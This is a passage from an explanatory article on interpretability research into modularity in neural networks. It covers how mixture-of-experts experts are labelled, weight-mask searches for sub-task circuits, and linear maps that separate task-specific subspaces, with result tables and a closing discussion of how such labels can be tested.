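| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| A list of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Labels made from many separate features | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Always answering "active" would score 0.67 on a balanced test like Herbst and colleagues', so their 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The choice of passages matters too. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on passages where the expert had its strongest effect, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage where it ran. An expert may have its strongest effect when it closes LaTeX brackets but do something else in most of the passages where it runs.

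The labels in the last row come from a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 45 features that best predicted when it ran and had a language model describe them together. One description covers both instructions in the programming language C and the names of herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. The penalty for using experts unevenly may also contribute, because it pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts when a training batch covers only a few subjects.

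*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* gives another reason to doubt that experts correspond to subjects. A router multiplies a token's internal vector by a matrix, so it has to send tokens with similar vectors to similar experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same expert. Understanding what an expert does therefore requires understanding how the model arranges its internal vectors, which is also an unsolved problem.

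Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions by 60 models and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two different models' solutions to the same question shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as one model's solutions to different questions. This is hard to reconcile with experts that specialise in branches of mathematics. It fits better with experts that do narrow jobs such as closing brackets, because two models can write up the same solution in quite different styles.

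The finding that unrelated prompts can activate the same experts in gpt-oss also applies mainly while the model is reading the prompt. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm once the text included an answer. Labels based only on prompts could therefore miss what an expert does while the model writes.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among the neurons inside the experts. For each kind of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese, they scored every neuron by

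importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of the vector it adds to the output when a is 1, and the sum runs over all tokens. They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Two random sets would share about 6%.

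The neurons for one subject were spread unevenly over experts that also processed other subjects. Between 13 and 23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons that were important only for that subject, and together these experts held 66 to 83% of such neurons. The router also sent them more of the subject's tokens. An expert can therefore matter more for medical text and still process a lot of code. Differences in vocabulary explain part of the pattern, but most of it remained when Zhou and colleagues compared only tokens that occur in every kind of text.

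Zhou and colleagues also removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3 and found that its performance depended on which ones they kept. The model scored 66.8 on a set of programming problems when they kept the neurons most important for five kinds of generated text, but 4.0 when they chose the neurons for eleven kinds.

The importance of individual neurons kept changing during pretraining, even when the router's choices barely changed. In two models, the rank correlation in importance between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34 and 0.45. Labels given to parts of a half-trained model will therefore probably need to be redone later in training.

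These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because an expert seems to perform several narrow tasks and also lean towards certain subjects. A label such as "the medical expert" would leave out much of what it does, and a label based on its strongest effects can be accurate but incomplete.

### Searching for a sub-task with weight masks

The second approach starts from the sub-task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for a small set of weights that can do a chosen sub-task without the rest of the network:

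1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight its own adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). Start with a probability of 0.9.
3. Keep or remove each weight at random with these probabilities, and run the network on examples of the sub-task only.
4. Adjust the numbers to lower the sub-task loss plus α Σ lᵢ. The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so mainly the ones that the sub-task needs survive.
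5. At the end, keep the weights with a probability above 0.5.

The result is a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep. Each weight is either kept or removed, because a mask that could also rescale weights might give the network a new function. Removing weights also changes the computation, so the masked network may still do the sub-task in a way that the full network doesn't. An inverted mask keeps only the weights that the original one removed, which shows whether the network can work without the part.

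In one test, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The two masks shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the network had partly separated the operations. With the addition mask in place, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

The other test asked for the same operation twice. The network received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough, and Csordás and colleagues presented the pairs to the feedforward network one at a time so that it could have used the same weights for both. It learned addition twice. The accuracies for this network and for an LSTM were:

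| Weights in use | Feedforward: a + b (%) | Feedforward: c + d (%) | LSTM: a + b (%) | LSTM: c + d (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| All except those in the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The last two rows are close to a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B does the reverse. Neuroscientists use this pattern as evidence that two functions depend on separate machinery in the brain. Here the two separate parts both do addition, so a double dissociation doesn't show that two parts do different kinds of work. Someone who found these two adders without knowing the task might well give them different names.

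Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse an adder because the same weights must both move data to the right place and transform it. In a module network, the plan moves the data instead.

The lack of reuse also affected new combinations. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on subsets that still contained enough information to work out all the rules. If the networks had applied general rules, the weights needed for a subset should also have handled the remaining commands. But with only those weights, accuracy on the remaining commands dropped sharply for both the LSTM and the Transformer. In one case, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the action "jump", which suggests that the network had separate weights for recognising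 particular combinations. Csordás and colleagues found similar drops on harder mathematics problems when they trained the mask on easier ones.

They also trained masks for image classifiers, using every class but one. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often have a blue background too.

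### Parts that no single neuron belongs to

A network can also separate two sub-tasks without giving either its own neurons. Suppose the outputs of two neurons are n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b, where a matters only for task A and b only for task B. Removing either neuron harms both tasks. But (n₁ + n₂)/2 = a and (n₁ − n₂)/2 = b, so removing one of these combinations harms only one task.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla searched for such combinations. They multiplied the vector of neuron outputs by a matrix Q and divided the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They allowed three kinds of matrix:

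- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each part is a set of neurons.
- A *rotation* mixes neurons but preserves all lengths and angles. It separates a and b in the example above.
- A *general linear map* can also stretch and skew, as long as it remains reversible. If n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b, no rotation separates the two, but n₁ − n₂ gives a and n₂ gives b.

For their main test, Saha and colleagues used recurrent networks with 256 neurons. They trained Q so that a simple readout could solve each task from its own part. They then set one part to zero at every time step, converted the result back into neuron outputs and let the network continue. Their double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if the difference is negative.

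One network had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. These are the average accuracies over ten networks with a general linear map:

| Part removed | Motion (%) | Colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion part | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour part | 84.6 | 55.8 |

The intended drops average 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended drop gives a score of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing is right half the time, which limits the score on this task to about 0.37. Permutations and rotations both scored close to zero.

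Other networks learned eleven tasks at once. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two with little in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The result depended on whether neurons converted their total input to output with softplus, which is always positive, or tanh, which lies between −1 and 1.

| How they formed the parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
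|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a trained permutation scored only 0.08. Someone who removed neurons one group at a time would have concluded that these networks had no division of labour between the tasks.

The 0.47 is the best result from several settings, and a flexible enough search might create a division instead of finding one, so Saha and colleagues ran controls. In the motion and colour networks, trained maps scored 0.26 on average in this comparison, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, the best score was 0.05. The search therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation in every case.

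Their evidence for larger models is weaker. They separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the maps on matched examples, such as the same scene in two artistic styles, and tested them mainly by retrieval. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours in one part and counted how many shared its style or content. In the Swin-Base image model, neighbours in the style part shared the image's style more often than neighbours in the content part did: 1.1 times as often after a permutation, 7.2 times after a rotation and 16.1 times after a general linear map.

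Retrieval shows that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose removing the content part to see whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but can still judge texture.

The difference matters in their own motion and colour networks. An older method finds the single direction in a network's activity that best predicts each variable. One direction almost perfectly predicted the signal that sets what the network should report, and the directions for motion and colour each explained about 77% of the variation in their variable. But removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a point.

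### Working without a stated job

None of these methods needs a plan, so they can be used on existing networks and on tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps. Some can also find parts nobody would have thought to name, such as an expert for Iranian provinces. Masks and linear maps require examples of the chosen sub-task, and Saha and colleagues generated 640,000 stylised images to separate content from style. These two methods also can't find a sub-task that the analyst didn't think to look for.

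The main problem is that these modules have no stated job to score them against. If attend[truck] marks a barn, it has made a mistake. If a module that handles mostly dogs is also selected for some pictures of sofas, it may have made a mistake, "dogs" may be the wrong label, or the module may respond to soft textures. The analyst can always change the label to fit. The scores for experts are affected too, because the same method of writing labels scores above 0.8 or about 0.3 depending on which passages someone decides the label has to cover.

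Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and testing them by ablation and on unfamiliar kinds of text. For a fair test, the analyst should write down the label and use it to predict which new examples the network will handle worse without the part, before removing it. Removing a random part of the same size provides a baseline, which matters because arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network can also look specialised.
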